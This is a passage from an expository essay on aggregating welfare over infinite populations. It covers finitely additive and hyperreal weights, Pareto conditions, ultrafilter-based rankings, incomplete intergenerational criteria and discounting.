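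Another reply is that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop. If agreement among countably many groups should bind society, it seems that agreement among uncountably many should too. But then a group's weight would always have to be the sum of its members' weights, which would rule out the familiar model of a large country as a continuum. Hardly anyone wants to accept that, so on this view we should not require countable additivity either.

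Easwaran answers this for probabilities by returning to the bets. If a person accepts only strictly favourable bets, each bet must include a small bonus. We can choose countably many bonuses with a small total, as in the example above, but uncountably many positive bonuses have an infinite sum, so the certain loss disappears. The betting argument therefore supports countable additivity and nothing stronger. A similar answer works for groups of people. A group can strictly approve of a change with bounded gains only if it has positive weight. At most ten groups without common members can each have at least a tenth of the total weight, at most a hundred can each have at least a hundredth, and so on, so at most countably many can have positive weight. The principle that society must approve whenever every group strictly approves therefore never applies to uncountably many such groups, and it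 gives us countable additivity and nothing stronger without our having to choose that limit.

Defenders of finite additivity can also point out that, besides allowing fair infinite lotteries, it can supply best options where none would otherwise exist. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster announces a probability for an event and one for its complement. The forecaster's loss is the squared error of each forecast, plus a penalty of ½ for each forecast on the wrong side of ½. As the forecasts approach ½, from above for the event and from below for the complement, the loss approaches 0.5 if the event happens and 1.5 if it does not. At exactly ½ the loss is 1 in both cases, so no forecast reaches the limit of 0.5 and 1.5. No countably additive randomisation reaches it either, but a finitely additive one over the forecasts just above ½ does. Schervish and colleagues prove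 that, with such randomisations allowed, every decision problem whose losses have a lower bound has a minimax rule, one that makes the worst expected loss as small as possible. The holidaymakers' society is likewise a limit that no ordinary weights reach.

The most natural reply, I think, is that nobody ever accepts infinitely many bets, and no government ever approves a change for infinitely many pairs one at a time. After any finite number of steps, society is better off by its own standards and has not incurred the loss of ½. This answers the betting argument, where a single person has to complete an infinite series of transactions. It is less convincing for groups, because they can act separately. Suppose each pair lives in its own town, and each town has a council that decides for that town alone, using society's weights. Each council has only one decision to make, and each approves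 the change. The change then happens everywhere, and the population is worse off by ½ according to society's own weights.

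## When no weights exist, and what can replace them

The holidaymakers' society has no ordinary weights, but finitely additive ones still describe it. Some societies have neither kind, even though they satisfy Pareto indifference and Pareto preference. In each failure below, some benefit would have to be worth more than every real number. We can either exclude that benefit or stop measuring value in real numbers.

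### A person who would need infinite weight

Consider four outcomes, a person called B, and an endless list of people $C_1, C_2, C_3, \dots$ with the following utilities.

| | $P$ | $Q$ | $R$ | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $C_n$ | 1 | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | 0 |
| Society | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a move from one lottery to another changes the probabilities of $P$, $Q$ and $R$ by $p$, $q$ and $r$. Then B gains $-p$, person $C_n$ gains $p + q/n + r/n^2$, and society gains $q$.

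If nobody loses, $p$ cannot be positive, because B would lose. It cannot be negative, because $C_n$'s gain approaches $p$ as $n$ grows. So $p = 0$. Multiplying $C_n$'s gain by $n$ then gives $q + r/n \ge 0$ for every $n$, so $q \ge 0$. Society therefore does not lose, and Pareto preference holds. If everyone is indifferent, the same argument applies to the move and to its reverse, so $q = 0$ and Pareto indifference holds.

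Suppose that some non-negative, finitely additive weights represent this society. Every $C_n$ gains from $R$, but $R$ is worth nothing to society, so each $C_n$ has weight zero. If the $C_n$ have a finite combined weight, the weights then make $Q$ worth zero, for the same reason as the holidaymakers' city, but society values $Q$ at 1.

An infinite combined weight would not help, because B would need infinite weight as well. Take any positive number $t$ and a small enough multiple of the move with $p = -1$, $q = t$ and $r = -t^2/4$. Up to scale, B gains 1, society gains $t$, and $C_n$ gains

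$$-1 + \frac{t}{n} - \frac{t^2}{4n^2} = -\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2n}\Big)^2,$$

which is never positive. Nobody except B gains, so a unit for B alone must be worth at least $t$ to society. Since $t$ was arbitrary, no real number is large enough, and the step that extended the linear rule to all bounded profiles fails. Measuring the $C_n$'s utilities in other units makes no difference, because only the signs of their gains matter.

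Non-negative weights can approximate this society's values as closely as we like. If B and $C_n$ each have weight $n$ and everyone else has weight 0, the weighted sum is 0 for $P$, 1 for $Q$ and $1/n$ for $R$. As $n$ grows, these values approach society's, but the weights grow without limit. Allowing negative weights gives an exact match, since $W = 3u_B - u_{C_1} + 4u_{C_2}$. The example is consistent with Zhou's theorem that Pareto preference yields a non-negative linear rule. McCarthy and colleagues note that his statement is close to a version that defines the rule only on the span of the gain profiles. In this example, the rule is non-negative on that span.

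There is no common improvement here, because whenever B gains, $p$ is negative and all sufficiently late $C_n$ lose. Strong Pareto fails because moving from the status quo to $R$ helps every $C_n$ and harms nobody, yet society is indifferent. With finitely many outcomes, Strong Pareto and Pareto indifference together guarantee ordinary weights, so Strong Pareto had to fail in this example, where no such weights exist.

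If a common bound limits everyone's utility, there is a simple test for whether finitely additive weights exist. Non-negative weights with a total of at most $K$ exist exactly when

$$L(g) \le K\max\big(0, \sup_i g_i\big)$$

for every profile $g$ in the span, so that society never gains more than $K$ times the largest individual gain. Weights with total $K$ clearly satisfy this. Conversely, the Hahn–Banach theorem extends $L$ to all bounded profiles while preserving the inequality. A profile in which nobody gains then has a value of at most zero, so the extension is non-negative. A common improvement always supplies a suitable $K$. In the example no $K$ works, because society can gain $t$ while B gains 1 and nobody else gains anything.

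Nascimento needs a similar limit on trade-offs for finite groups, to make everyone's weight positive when society satisfies Strong Pareto only roughly. He adapts it from proper efficiency in optimisation theory, which requires any one person's gain to be at most some fixed multiple of the largest loss to others. He also points out that showing a violation of his condition typically means checking infinitely many inequalities, which nobody can do.

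### Too many gains, or too many people

Strong Pareto does not always lead to real weights. Suppose we can number the people and every conceivable gain profile occurs, up to scale. We saw earlier that a non-negative, real-valued linear rule then depends on only finitely many people. Everyone else could gain without society gaining, so no such rule can satisfy Strong Pareto.

The proof needed profiles with unbounded gains, so bounding utility avoids the problem. Feng, Ke and McMillan (2022) also show in *Utilitarianism and social discounting with countably many generations* that, under some additional assumptions, the Pareto condition is equivalent to utilitarian aggregation with unique weights. A countably infinite population therefore does not by itself prevent weights from existing.

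With uncountably many people, the weighted sum of gains can be infinite even when no one gains more than one unit. Suppose society can give one unit to any single person or to all the members of any group. Under Strong Pareto, each person has a positive weight. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, let $A_k$ be the group of people whose weight is greater than $1/k$. Every person belongs to some $A_k$. If all these groups were finite, the population would be countable, so at least one is infinite, and giving one unit to each of its members makes the weighted sum infinite.

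Suppose each member of that infinite $A_k$ gets one unit. For any $N$, everyone finds this at least as good as giving a unit to only $N$ of them, which is worth more than $N/k$. The benefit to the whole group is therefore worth more than every real number. This problem did not arise for the population on an interval because utility varied continuously, so helping one person meant also helping the neighbours.

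Weights with an infinite total cause no problem if, for every pair of outcomes, the absolute values of everyone's gains and losses have a finite sum. Society can then give each person weight 1 and add up the gains and losses, which satisfies Strong Pareto. For example, society may be able to give every person $i$ a benefit of $1/2^i$, which is worth 1 in total, but never a full unit to everyone. In a countable population, we could also choose each person's units so that the weights have a finite total, but as we saw earlier, this is impossible in an uncountable one.

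### When each choice affects finitely many people

The simplest way to keep every person's weight positive is to compare only options that differ for finitely many people. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, obtains a sum in this setting without assuming expected utility. Each person is in some state, such as a state of health, and the same states are possible for everyone. Society ranks two options if and only if they differ for finitely many people.

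Pivato makes two further assumptions. Swapping finitely many people makes no difference, and people who are in the same state under both options do not affect the ranking (separability). He proves that there must then be a single utility function $u$ on states such that society ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ exactly when

$$\sum_i \big(u(x_i) - u(y_i)\big) \ge 0.$$

Only finitely many terms differ from zero, so the sum always makes sense, however large the population.

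The values of $u$ need not be real numbers. They are real if we also assume that enough copies of any improvement, each for different people, outweigh any other change that affects finitely many people. When one of the states is non-existence, this condition leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any finite population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely better than non-existence is preferable.

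Without the condition, "sum" means much less than it does in Harsanyi's theorem. Pivato's example is leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off people first and goes on to the next worst off if there is a tie. Leximin is usually considered a rival of utilitarianism, but it can be written as a sum of people's utilities in this weaker sense. Each person at welfare level $v$ contributes −1 to an entry reserved for level $v$, so each entry in the total is minus the number of people at that level. The higher of two totals is the one with fewer people at the lowest level where they differ.

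Under this approach, society's preferences are incomplete, because they never rank two policies whose effects differ for infinitely many people. That may not matter to a charity choosing which patients to treat, but it might matter to a government setting a permanent tax.

### Utilities that are not single numbers

McCarthy and colleagues keep changes that affect infinitely many people and give up real-valued utilities instead. Their utilities lie in a partially ordered vector space, which is a set of values that we can add, multiply by real numbers and compare, though some pairs of values may be unranked. In one of their examples, a person's utility for $f$ units of fame, $l$ of love and $m$ of money is

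$$\Big(\frac{2f + l}{3},\; \frac{f + 2l}{3},\; m\Big).$$

A bundle is at least as good as another if neither of its first two entries is lower. Money matters only when both bundles have the same first two entries. So this person cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, which violates completeness, but prefers two units of either to one of the other. They also prefer any extra fame to any amount of money, which violates continuity. No real-valued utility function could therefore represent these preferences.

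Theorem 17 of McCarthy and colleagues is a version of Harsanyi's theorem for such utilities and for populations of any size. Suppose that all the individuals and society rank lotteries in accordance with independence, and that society satisfies Pareto indifference, Pareto preference and Strong Pareto. For people who cannot compare some lotteries, we also need the fourth condition from Theorem 6. There is then one partially ordered vector space $V$ in which everyone's utility and society's utility take their values, and a linear map $S$ such that

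$$W(x) = S\big(u_1(x), u_2(x), \dots\big).$$

(The list is written here for a numbered population.) The map extends summation, so it adds the entries if all but finitely many are zero. No weights appear in the formula because the theorem expresses every person's utility in units of social value. Theorem 8, a more general result of the same kind, shows that for any utilities with convex range, the Pareto conditions hold exactly when such a space and map exist.

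To construct $V$, we start with all conceivable gain profiles. We count a profile as non-negative if it is the sum of a profile without losses and a positive multiple of a change that society finds at least as good as no change. Two profiles have the same value if each is at least as high as the other. Apart from this, the social value of a profile is the profile itself. The Pareto conditions ensure that the new comparisons never contradict society's ranking of lotteries. We need neither bounded utilities nor a common improvement, because we never have to reduce a whole profile to one real number.

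The same construction works for B and the $C_n$, although that society satisfies only Pareto indifference and Pareto preference. Since $R$ is worth nothing to society, each $C_n$ has value zero on its own. Since $P$ is worth nothing, a unit for B is worth as much as a unit for all the $C_n$ together, and by the earlier calculation this is more than any multiple of $Q$. Although the weights are no longer real numbers, society still has complete and continuous preferences over lotteries, with real-valued utility.

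In general, though, Theorems 8 and 17 allow societies that rank very little. Suppose that two people have utilities $x$ and $-x$ for a quantity $x$, and that society finds any two different amounts incomparable. The Pareto conditions all hold, because none of them requires society to rank different amounts. We can write the first person's utility as $(x, 0)$ and the second's as $(0, -x)$, where one pair is at least as high as another only if both its entries are. Society's utility is then the sum, $(x, -x)$, as the theorems say, but this doesn't help society choose between different amounts.

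The map $S$ also has no explicit formula. The last step of the proof arbitrarily extends a linear map to all lists of values, which in general requires the axiom of choice. If lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes and we want every utility to be an expected value, another drawback is that society may rank two lotteries equally even though their values differ.

We can say more about the social ranking if we can compare different people's welfare from the start. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) assume a single ranking of prospects shared by everybody, and show that three axioms about Pareto and impartiality then determine the social ranking. The social ranking maximises expected total utility, with values that may be vectors, exactly when the shared ranking satisfies independence.

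### The same infinitesimal weight for everyone

Let an outcome again be any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, where the $i$th number is person $i$'s utility. If the weights are real numbers, society must count some people far more than others to satisfy Strong Pareto. In their Example 10, McCarthy and colleagues instead give everyone the same infinitesimal weight, which is a positive number smaller than every positive real number.

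We can obtain such weights from the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal members. We fix a non-principal ultrafilter on the whole numbers and let each infinite sequence of real numbers stand for a hyperreal number. Two sequences stand for the same number if the ultrafilter gives weight 1 to the set of positions where they agree. We add, multiply and compare sequences position by position. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number, $\omega$, because its terms eventually exceed any given real number. Its reciprocal, 1, ½, ⅓, …, is infinitesimal.

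Now let the value of a gain profile be its whole sequence of running averages, rather than just the real number we got by taking the sequence's limit along the ultrafilter to build a Banach limit. If person 5 alone gains one unit, the averages are 0, 0, 0, 0, ⅕, ⅙, …, which agrees with $1/\omega$ from the fifth position on. The same holds for every other person from their own position on, so each has weight $1/\omega$. If everyone gains one unit, the value is 1. If somebody gains and nobody loses, the averages are positive from some point on, so Strong Pareto holds.

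These weights resolve the dilemma about the holidaymakers. The coast is worth 1, and the value of the city is the sequence

$$\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n}{n} \quad\text{for } n = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

which is positive but infinitesimal. So society prefers the city to the mountains, as everyone does. It also prefers any lottery that offers the coast with a positive real probability, and the mountains otherwise, to the city. All but finitely many people share this preference as well. A society with real-valued utility had to violate one of these two judgements.

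In exchange, society gives up continuity. The city ranks between the mountains and the coast, but no mixture of those two with real probabilities is exactly as good as the city. Continuity also fails when lives are at stake. Society now has a reason to save a million people when nothing else is affected, which it lacked under purely finitely additive weights. But the million people together have weight $10^6/\omega$, so a one-in-a-billion chance of giving everyone a single unit outweighs saving them. Someone who thinks that every action has at least a tiny, real-valued probability of affecting a fixed share of an infinite population by amounts of this size would almost never base a decision on how it affects the people nearby.

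We can restore a kind of continuity by allowing probabilities to be infinitesimal too. Helping one person is then as good as a $1/\omega$ chance of helping everyone. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that supporters of this approach may want to rework the theorems using the larger number system instead of the real numbers, and they expect most results to survive almost unchanged. However, an ordinary one-in-a-billion chance of helping everyone would still outweigh helping the million people.

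The example also shows that infinitesimals alone do not give every conceivable profile a value. McCarthy and colleagues allow society's values to be real, infinitesimal, or a sum of the two, but never infinite. If each person $i$ gains $i$ units, the profile's value would have to be infinite, like that of the similar profile in the fund example. If all hyperreal numbers are allowed, its value is $(\omega + 1)/2$.

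### Infinite totals

If social welfare can take infinite values, society can evaluate every conceivable profile and still satisfy Strong Pareto. *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (Pivato 2008) defines a linear, increasing, hyperreal-valued function on all infinite sequences of real utilities, including those that grow exponentially. The resulting ranking is complete and treats all generations equally.

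Pivato's 2011 paper extends the approach to uncountable populations, where we cannot add up utilities one person at a time. Instead, we compute the total utility of every finite group. An ultrafilter on the collection of finite groups defines which sets of groups count as "almost all", and we choose it so that each person belongs to almost all finite groups. Society prefers $x$ to $y$ if the total is higher under $x$ for almost all finite groups. Each person has weight 1, and giving one unit of utility to everyone in an infinite group has infinite value, so the contradiction for uncountable populations disappears.

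To characterise these rankings, Pivato adds a continuity condition to separability and indifference to finite swaps. Under this condition, society must prefer $x$ to $y$ if, for almost all finite groups, it would prefer $x$ to $y$ when the choice affected only that group's members, whatever everyone else's outcomes were. He shows why something like this is needed by rounding average utility to the nearest real number. Ranking by the rounded average satisfies the other conditions but ignores any change that affects only finitely many people, as a Banach limit does.

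Ord (2025) gives a general argument for hyperreal values in *Evaluating the Infinite*. If $+\infty$ is the only infinite value, all infinitely valuable things are equally good, so giving everyone two units is no better than giving everyone one. Some economists and philosophers avoid infinite values by assuming that utility is bounded or that later benefits matter less. Ord objects that these assumptions also change how we rank options in finite cases. Using a hyperreal total does not change these rankings, because it equals the ordinary sum whenever only finitely many people are affected.

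It does not solve every problem that infinity creates. In a model with an exponentially growing economy, Pivato finds a "Paradox of Eternal Deferral". As a simple illustration, suppose that a harvest doubles each year until someone eats it. Each postponement raises total utility, so no year is the best one to eat it, and a society that always postpones gets nothing. A better number system cannot fix this, because the problem is that the set of options has no best member.

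A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on the ultrafilter. Suppose that we use running totals for a sequence of generations and consider a policy with the gains

$$1,\; -2,\; 2,\; -2,\; 2,\; \dots$$

The totals alternate between 1 and −1. If the odd positions have weight 1, the policy is worth 1 and society accepts it, but if the even positions have weight 1, the policy is worth −1 and society rejects it. No fact about the generations favours one ultrafilter over the other, so the choice is arbitrary. The ultrafilter still differs from an invisible dictator, because it selects the points at which we read off the total, not the people whose gains count.

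We also cannot write down a complete ranking of this kind explicitly. Pivato reports that William Zame and Luc Lauwers independently showed that we cannot construct any "reasonable" complete ranking of infinite utility streams from the standard axioms without the axiom of choice. Societies that want to treat generations equally, satisfy Strong Pareto and rank everything will therefore lack an explicit formula whether or not they use hyperreal numbers.

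### Rankings with gaps

A society can avoid arbitrary verdicts by keeping only the comparisons on which all the ultrafilters agree. Pivato proves that, if we impose no symmetries beyond finite swaps, $x$ then ranks at least as high as $y$ exactly when there is a finite group $E$ of people such that the total gain from choosing $x$ over $y$ is at least zero for every finite group that contains $E$. We can often check this condition directly, without using ultrafilters. Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne had already proposed the same rule for countable populations.

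Economists have studied several other incomplete rankings for sequences of generations. Under Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra's rule, a policy is acceptable if the total gain up to some generation is at least zero and nobody loses after that. Under the catching-up rule, it is acceptable if the running total of gains is at least zero from some generation onwards. The table applies these rules to four policies.

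| Gains of generations 1, 2, 3, … | Basu–Mitra | Finite groups | Catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 1, 1, … | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2, −½, −¼, −⅛, … | No verdict | Accept | Accept |
| −1, 2, −1, 2, … | No verdict | No verdict | Accept |
| 1, −2, 2, −2, … | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

In the second row, every later generation loses, but the losses never add up to more than 1. In the third row, the finite-group rule gives no verdict because we can always add more losers to a finite group until its total is negative. The catching-up rule avoids this by adding up gains and losses generation by generation, in order.

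Catching-up also provides an explicit example of the vector-valued utilities of McCarthy and colleagues. Let society's utility for a lottery be the sequence of running totals of everyone's expected utilities, where two sequences count as equal if they differ at only finitely many positions. One sequence ranks at least as high as another if its running totals are at least as large from some position on. This utility is linear and satisfies Strong Pareto, and it equals the ordinary sum when only finitely many generations are affected. The construction requires neither an ultrafilter nor the axiom of choice, but society's preferences are incomplete.

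How much this matters depends on what society does when it cannot rank two options. Pivato suggests that for practical purposes we can treat such options as "virtually indifferent". That is harmless for a single choice, but it can lead to a loss over several. Let $D$ be the policy in the last row of the table, and let $D^+$ be the same policy with an extra half unit for the first generation. The running totals of $D^+$ alternate between 1.5 and −0.5, so society cannot rank it against doing nothing, and it cannot rank $D$ against doing nothing either. If society treats both pairs as ties, it may exchange $D^+$ for doing nothing and then doing nothing for $D$. The first generation then loses half a unit and nobody gains anything, although society ranks $D^+$ above $D$. To avoid this, society has to remember which options it has already turned down, or refuse to exchange options it cannot rank.

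## Equal weights, discounting and the order of counting

If a society's rule has weights, the Pareto conditions barely restrict their size. A rule can satisfy all of these conditions whether it gives the first generation 99% of the total weight or a billionth. Many people would add that everyone should count equally. From here on, we assume that utilities are comparable, so that one unit is the same benefit for everybody. In a finite population, equal treatment then means equal weights.

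### Swapping two people

If society is indifferent whenever two people swap their gains, everyone has the same weight. If the population is infinite and its total weight is finite, each person's weight must then be zero, as in de Finetti's lottery. So a society with ordinary weights on a countable population must either favour some people over others or ignore each person taken singly. The infinitesimal weights $1/\omega$ avoid this choice only because they are not real numbers.

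Giving up linearity does not help. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no real-valued function can rank utility streams (lists of utilities, one for each generation) and satisfy both Strong Pareto and indifference to swaps, as recounted in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018). A short proof uses only the utilities 0 and 1.

Number the rationals between 0 and 1 as $q_1, q_2, \dots$. For each real number $r$ between 0 and 1, let $x(r)$ be the stream in which generation $n$ has utility 1 if $q_n < r$ and 0 otherwise. Let $x^+(r)$ be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By Strong Pareto, $x^+(r)$ is better than $x(r)$, so there is a gap between their social values. Take a larger number $s$. The stream $x(s)$ has infinitely many more ones than $x(r)$, and a swap can move the extra 1 of $x^+(r)$ to one of those places, so $x(s)$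 is better than $x^+(r)$. The gaps for different values of $r$ therefore don't overlap. Each gap contains a rational, but there are uncountably many gaps and only countably many rationals, which is a contradiction.

### Reordering infinitely many people

A Banach limit is invariant under swaps of finitely many people because it gives each person zero weight. Finitely additive weights cannot be invariant under every permutation, meaning every way of redistributing the same gains among the same people, unless they give zero weight to every set of people, even infinite ones.

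Split the population into three infinite groups $A$, $B$ and $C$. One permutation exchanges the places of $A$ and $B$, and another those of $A$ and $C$, so all three groups must have the same weight. But a permutation can also exchange $A$ with $B$ and $C$ combined, because both sides are countably infinite. Hence

$$m(A) = m(B) + m(C) = 2m(A),$$

so $m(A) = 0$, and the whole population weighs nothing. The argument needs only addition and subtraction, so it excludes infinitesimal and infinite hyperreal weights as well.

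A weaker demand is that society's ranking of two options should not change when we reorder the people in both options in the same way, so that people's labels don't matter. For a real-valued linear rule, this demand is as strong as the previous one. A rule that meets it must be proportional to its reordered version. Both versions assign the same value to giving everyone one unit, so they are identical, and the same contradiction follows.

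Full indifference to permutations also conflicts with the Pareto conditions directly. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, give the example of the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Each has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a permutation of the other, yet the second is better for one person and worse for nobody. Strict Pareto fails too. Suppose there is one person at each of the utility levels

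$$\dots, \tfrac18, \tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac34, \tfrac78, \dots$$

If everybody moves up to the next level, everybody is better off, but the same levels are occupied as before.

Asheim and colleagues nevertheless keep indifference to all permutations, because a policy may change how many people each generation has and who they are. The people who exist under one policy then have no natural counterparts under the other, so it is unclear what "better for one person and worse for nobody" means. Their criterion gives weight only to people whose utility is below the lowest level around which infinitely many utilities cluster. In the stream 0, 1, 1, 1, …, that level is 1, so an improvement for the first person counts. In 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the level is 0, so no single person's improvement counts. The criterion is not one of Harsanyi's linear rules, because whether a gain matters depends on everyone's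 utility levels.

Many kinds of reordering lie between finite swaps and all permutations, but society has to choose among them arbitrarily. Two reorderings that only exchange neighbours provide an example.

| Reordering | Who changes places |
|---|---|
| First | 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, … |
| Second | 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7, … |

Carrying out the first reordering and then the second moves person 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, while 6 moves to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Now give one unit to each odd-numbered person. After both reorderings the units belong to persons 3, 5, 7, …, so person 1 has lost a unit and nobody has gained. A society that satisfies Strong Pareto may therefore be indifferent to either reordering alone, but not to both. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, finds that the largest sets of reorderings to which such a society could be indifferent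 all at once involve non-principal ultrafilters.

### Long-run shares

If every person has weight zero, we can still try to give each group a weight equal to its long-run share of the population. We count people in order, take the fraction of the first $n$ who belong to the group, and let $n$ grow. The even-numbered people together then have weight ½, as they should if everyone is equal.

But suppose we list the same people as

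$$1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, \dots,$$

with one even number after every two odd ones. Nobody has joined or left, but now the even numbers have a share of ⅓. This can reverse society's decisions. If the even-numbered people each gain 1 unit and the others each lose 0.6, society's gain is $\tfrac12 - 0.3 = 0.2$ in the first order and $\tfrac13 - 0.4$, about −0.07, in the second. By spacing the even numbers out further or bringing them closer together, we can give them any share from 0 to 1.

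Long-run shares stay the same when a reordering moves distant people by a vanishing fraction of their position. If person $t$ moves to place $\pi(t)$, this means that $\pi(t)/t$ approaches 1. Shifting everyone by a thousand places therefore leaves the shares unchanged. The new list above changes them because it moves person $2k$ to place $3k$, which is 1.5 times as far from the start.

Time puts generations in order but not the people within a generation, as Asheim and colleagues point out, and this can matter if the population grows quickly. Suppose each generation is twice as large as the last and half of its members gain from a policy. At the end of each generation, half of all the people counted so far have gained. But if we always count a generation's winners first, the share rises to about ⅔ halfway through each generation, and if we count them last, it falls to about ⅓. A list of strangers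 may have no natural order.

Even a fixed order does not always produce a share. Suppose the generations from $4^k$ up to but not including $2\cdot4^k$ each gain one unit, for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and the others gain nothing. Then generation 1 gains, as do generations 4 to 7, 16 to 31, and so on. The fraction of generations so far that have gained never settles, because it is about ⅔ at the end of each of these blocks and falls to ⅓ just before the next. Similarly, Lauwers (2010) states in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* that the fraction of numbers whose first digit is 1 swings between 1/9 and 5/9, and that an ultrafilter can pick out any value in that range.

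Banach limits give the profile of winning blocks an even wider range of values. We can build one that gives it the value 1 by averaging each profile over each winning block separately, then taking the limit of these averages along a non-principal ultrafilter. Because the blocks keep growing, this rule is shift-invariant for the same reason as the earlier limit of running averages. Averaging over the gaps between the blocks instead gives the value 0, and mixtures of the two rules give every value in between.

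| How society averages the profile | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Running averages from generation 1 | ⅓ to ⅔ |
| Discounted averages, as the discount rate approaches zero | about 0.497 to 0.503 |
| Any Banach limit | 0 to 1 |

The middle row uses the weights $(1-\delta)\delta^{t-1}$ for generation $t$, which add up to 1, and lets $\delta$ approach 1. These weights decline gradually, so where a block ends matters much less. Nakamura (2026) proves in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* that, in the limit, the discounted averages stay within the range of the running averages.

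The running average may also converge when Banach limits disagree. Jonsson and Voorneveld mention the stream with one 0, one 1, two 0s, two 1s, three 0s, three 1s and so on. Its long-run average is ½, but it contains runs of ones and of zeros of every length, so the construction above again produces every value from 0 to 1. All Banach limits agree on a stream if and only if the average over a long stretch of generations is close to the same number wherever the stretch begins. The condition is sufficient because shift-invariance lets us replace each generation's gain with the average over the next thousand or million generations without changing the value.

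### Weights that nobody can write down

So far we have used ultrafilters to choose among these values, and Lauwers proves that we cannot avoid some such device. He takes any finitely additive weights that give each whole number 0 and the set of all whole numbers 1, and uses them to construct a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it.

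We use an infinite set of numbers $n_0 < n_1 < n_2 < \dots$ as boundaries and colour the stretches between them alternately, with the numbers from $n_0$ up to $n_1$ red, those from $n_1$ up to $n_2$ blue, and so on. The set belongs to the collection if the red numbers weigh more than ½. Removing the boundary $n_0$ swaps red and blue, apart from finitely many numbers, which weigh nothing. So if red and blue have different weights, removing $n_0$ moves the set into or out of the collection. If both weigh exactly ½, we can remove boundaries so that every second blue stretch turns red, or so that the other blue stretches do. At least one of these choices adds weight to red and so puts the smaller set into the collection.

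Adrian Mathias had shown in 1977 that the existence of a non-Ramsey set does not follow from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, even together with the axiom of dependent choice. Dependent choice allows an endless sequence of choices, each depending on the ones before, and is enough for most of classical analysis. The full axiom of choice also allows uncountably many choices at once. So every proof that such weights exist needs more than dependent choice. The same is true of Banach limits and of the remainder term in any rule that is not a plain sum on all bounded profiles. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, adds that no computable probability measure is merely finitely additive, and concludes that agents with bounded powers cannot have merely finitely additive degrees of belief.

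The theorem concerns weights for every group, but an explicit rule may be enough for a society with fewer options. The fund for future generations had such a rule. The only weights that could not be given explicitly were those of groups the fund could not help separately, such as the odd-numbered generations.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, reaches a similar conclusion about rankings that need not come from weights. Zame calls a ranking of utility streams ethical if it is complete and transitive, ranks two streams equally when they differ only by finitely many swaps, and ranks one stream above another whenever every generation is strictly better off in the first. Banach limits are not ethical in this sense, because they assign no value to unanimous gains that shrink to zero, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

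Zame first draws two streams $x$ and $y$ at random, with each generation's utility independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the event that society prefers $x$ has a probability. Reordering finitely many generations does not affect the event, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law its probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, society prefers $y$ with the same probability. The two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and society is indifferent between $x$ and $y$ with probability 1. Therefore, society considers some stream $y^*$ exactly as good as almost every other stream.

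The streams in which each generation $n$ has utility at most $1 - 1/4^n$ have a total probability of about 0.69. Raising generation $n$'s utility by $\tfrac12\cdot 1/4^n$ in each of them only shifts the set, so the raised streams have the same probability. Almost all the original streams are as good as $y^*$, so almost all the raised ones are better than $y^*$, and the two sets can overlap only in a set of probability zero. But their probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So no probability can be defined for the event that society prefers $x$ to $y$, or none can be defined for the event that it is indifferent between them.

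From this Zame derives two results about what we can define.

| Axioms | What they leave out of reach |
|---|---|
| Zermelo–Fraenkel with dependent choice | A proof that an ethical ranking exists |
| Zermelo–Fraenkel with the full axiom of choice | A formula that provably defines an ethical ranking |

The formula in the second row may even use a real number and infinite ordinal numbers as parameters. Some formula may still define an ethical ranking in some models of set theory, but the result rules out a proof from the standard axioms that any given formula does so. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proves a counterpart of the first row for streams of zeros and ones. The Pareto condition there requires one stream to rank above another if it is better for infinitely many generations and worse for none.

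Zame wrongly stated in a preliminary claim that every ranking that respects finite swaps leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, Greinecker and Nielsen construct an ethical ranking that strictly ranks almost all pairs. Zame's main theorems still hold because they use the claim only for rankings whose preferences have probabilities. Greinecker and Nielsen also note that the proof about dependent choice assumes the consistency of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinity too large for the standard axioms to guarantee. Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi later proved a version of the result without this assumption.

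### Discounting

Unequal weights have the advantage that we can write them down. Economists usually let them shrink by a constant factor from one generation to the next. If the generations themselves care about the future, Harsanyi's theorem limits how fast the weights can shrink.

Feng and colleagues, who derive unique weights for an endless sequence of generations under some additional assumptions, find that a higher social discount rate goes with a more unequal assignment of weights. A simple model illustrates how this can happen. Let $v_t$ be the enjoyment that generation $t$ gets from its own consumption. Each generation also cares about its descendants' enjoyment, with a discount factor of 0.9, and society uses a factor $\beta$:

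$$U_t = v_t + 0.9\,v_{t+1} + 0.9^2\,v_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad W = v_1 + \beta v_2 + \beta^2 v_3 + \dots$$

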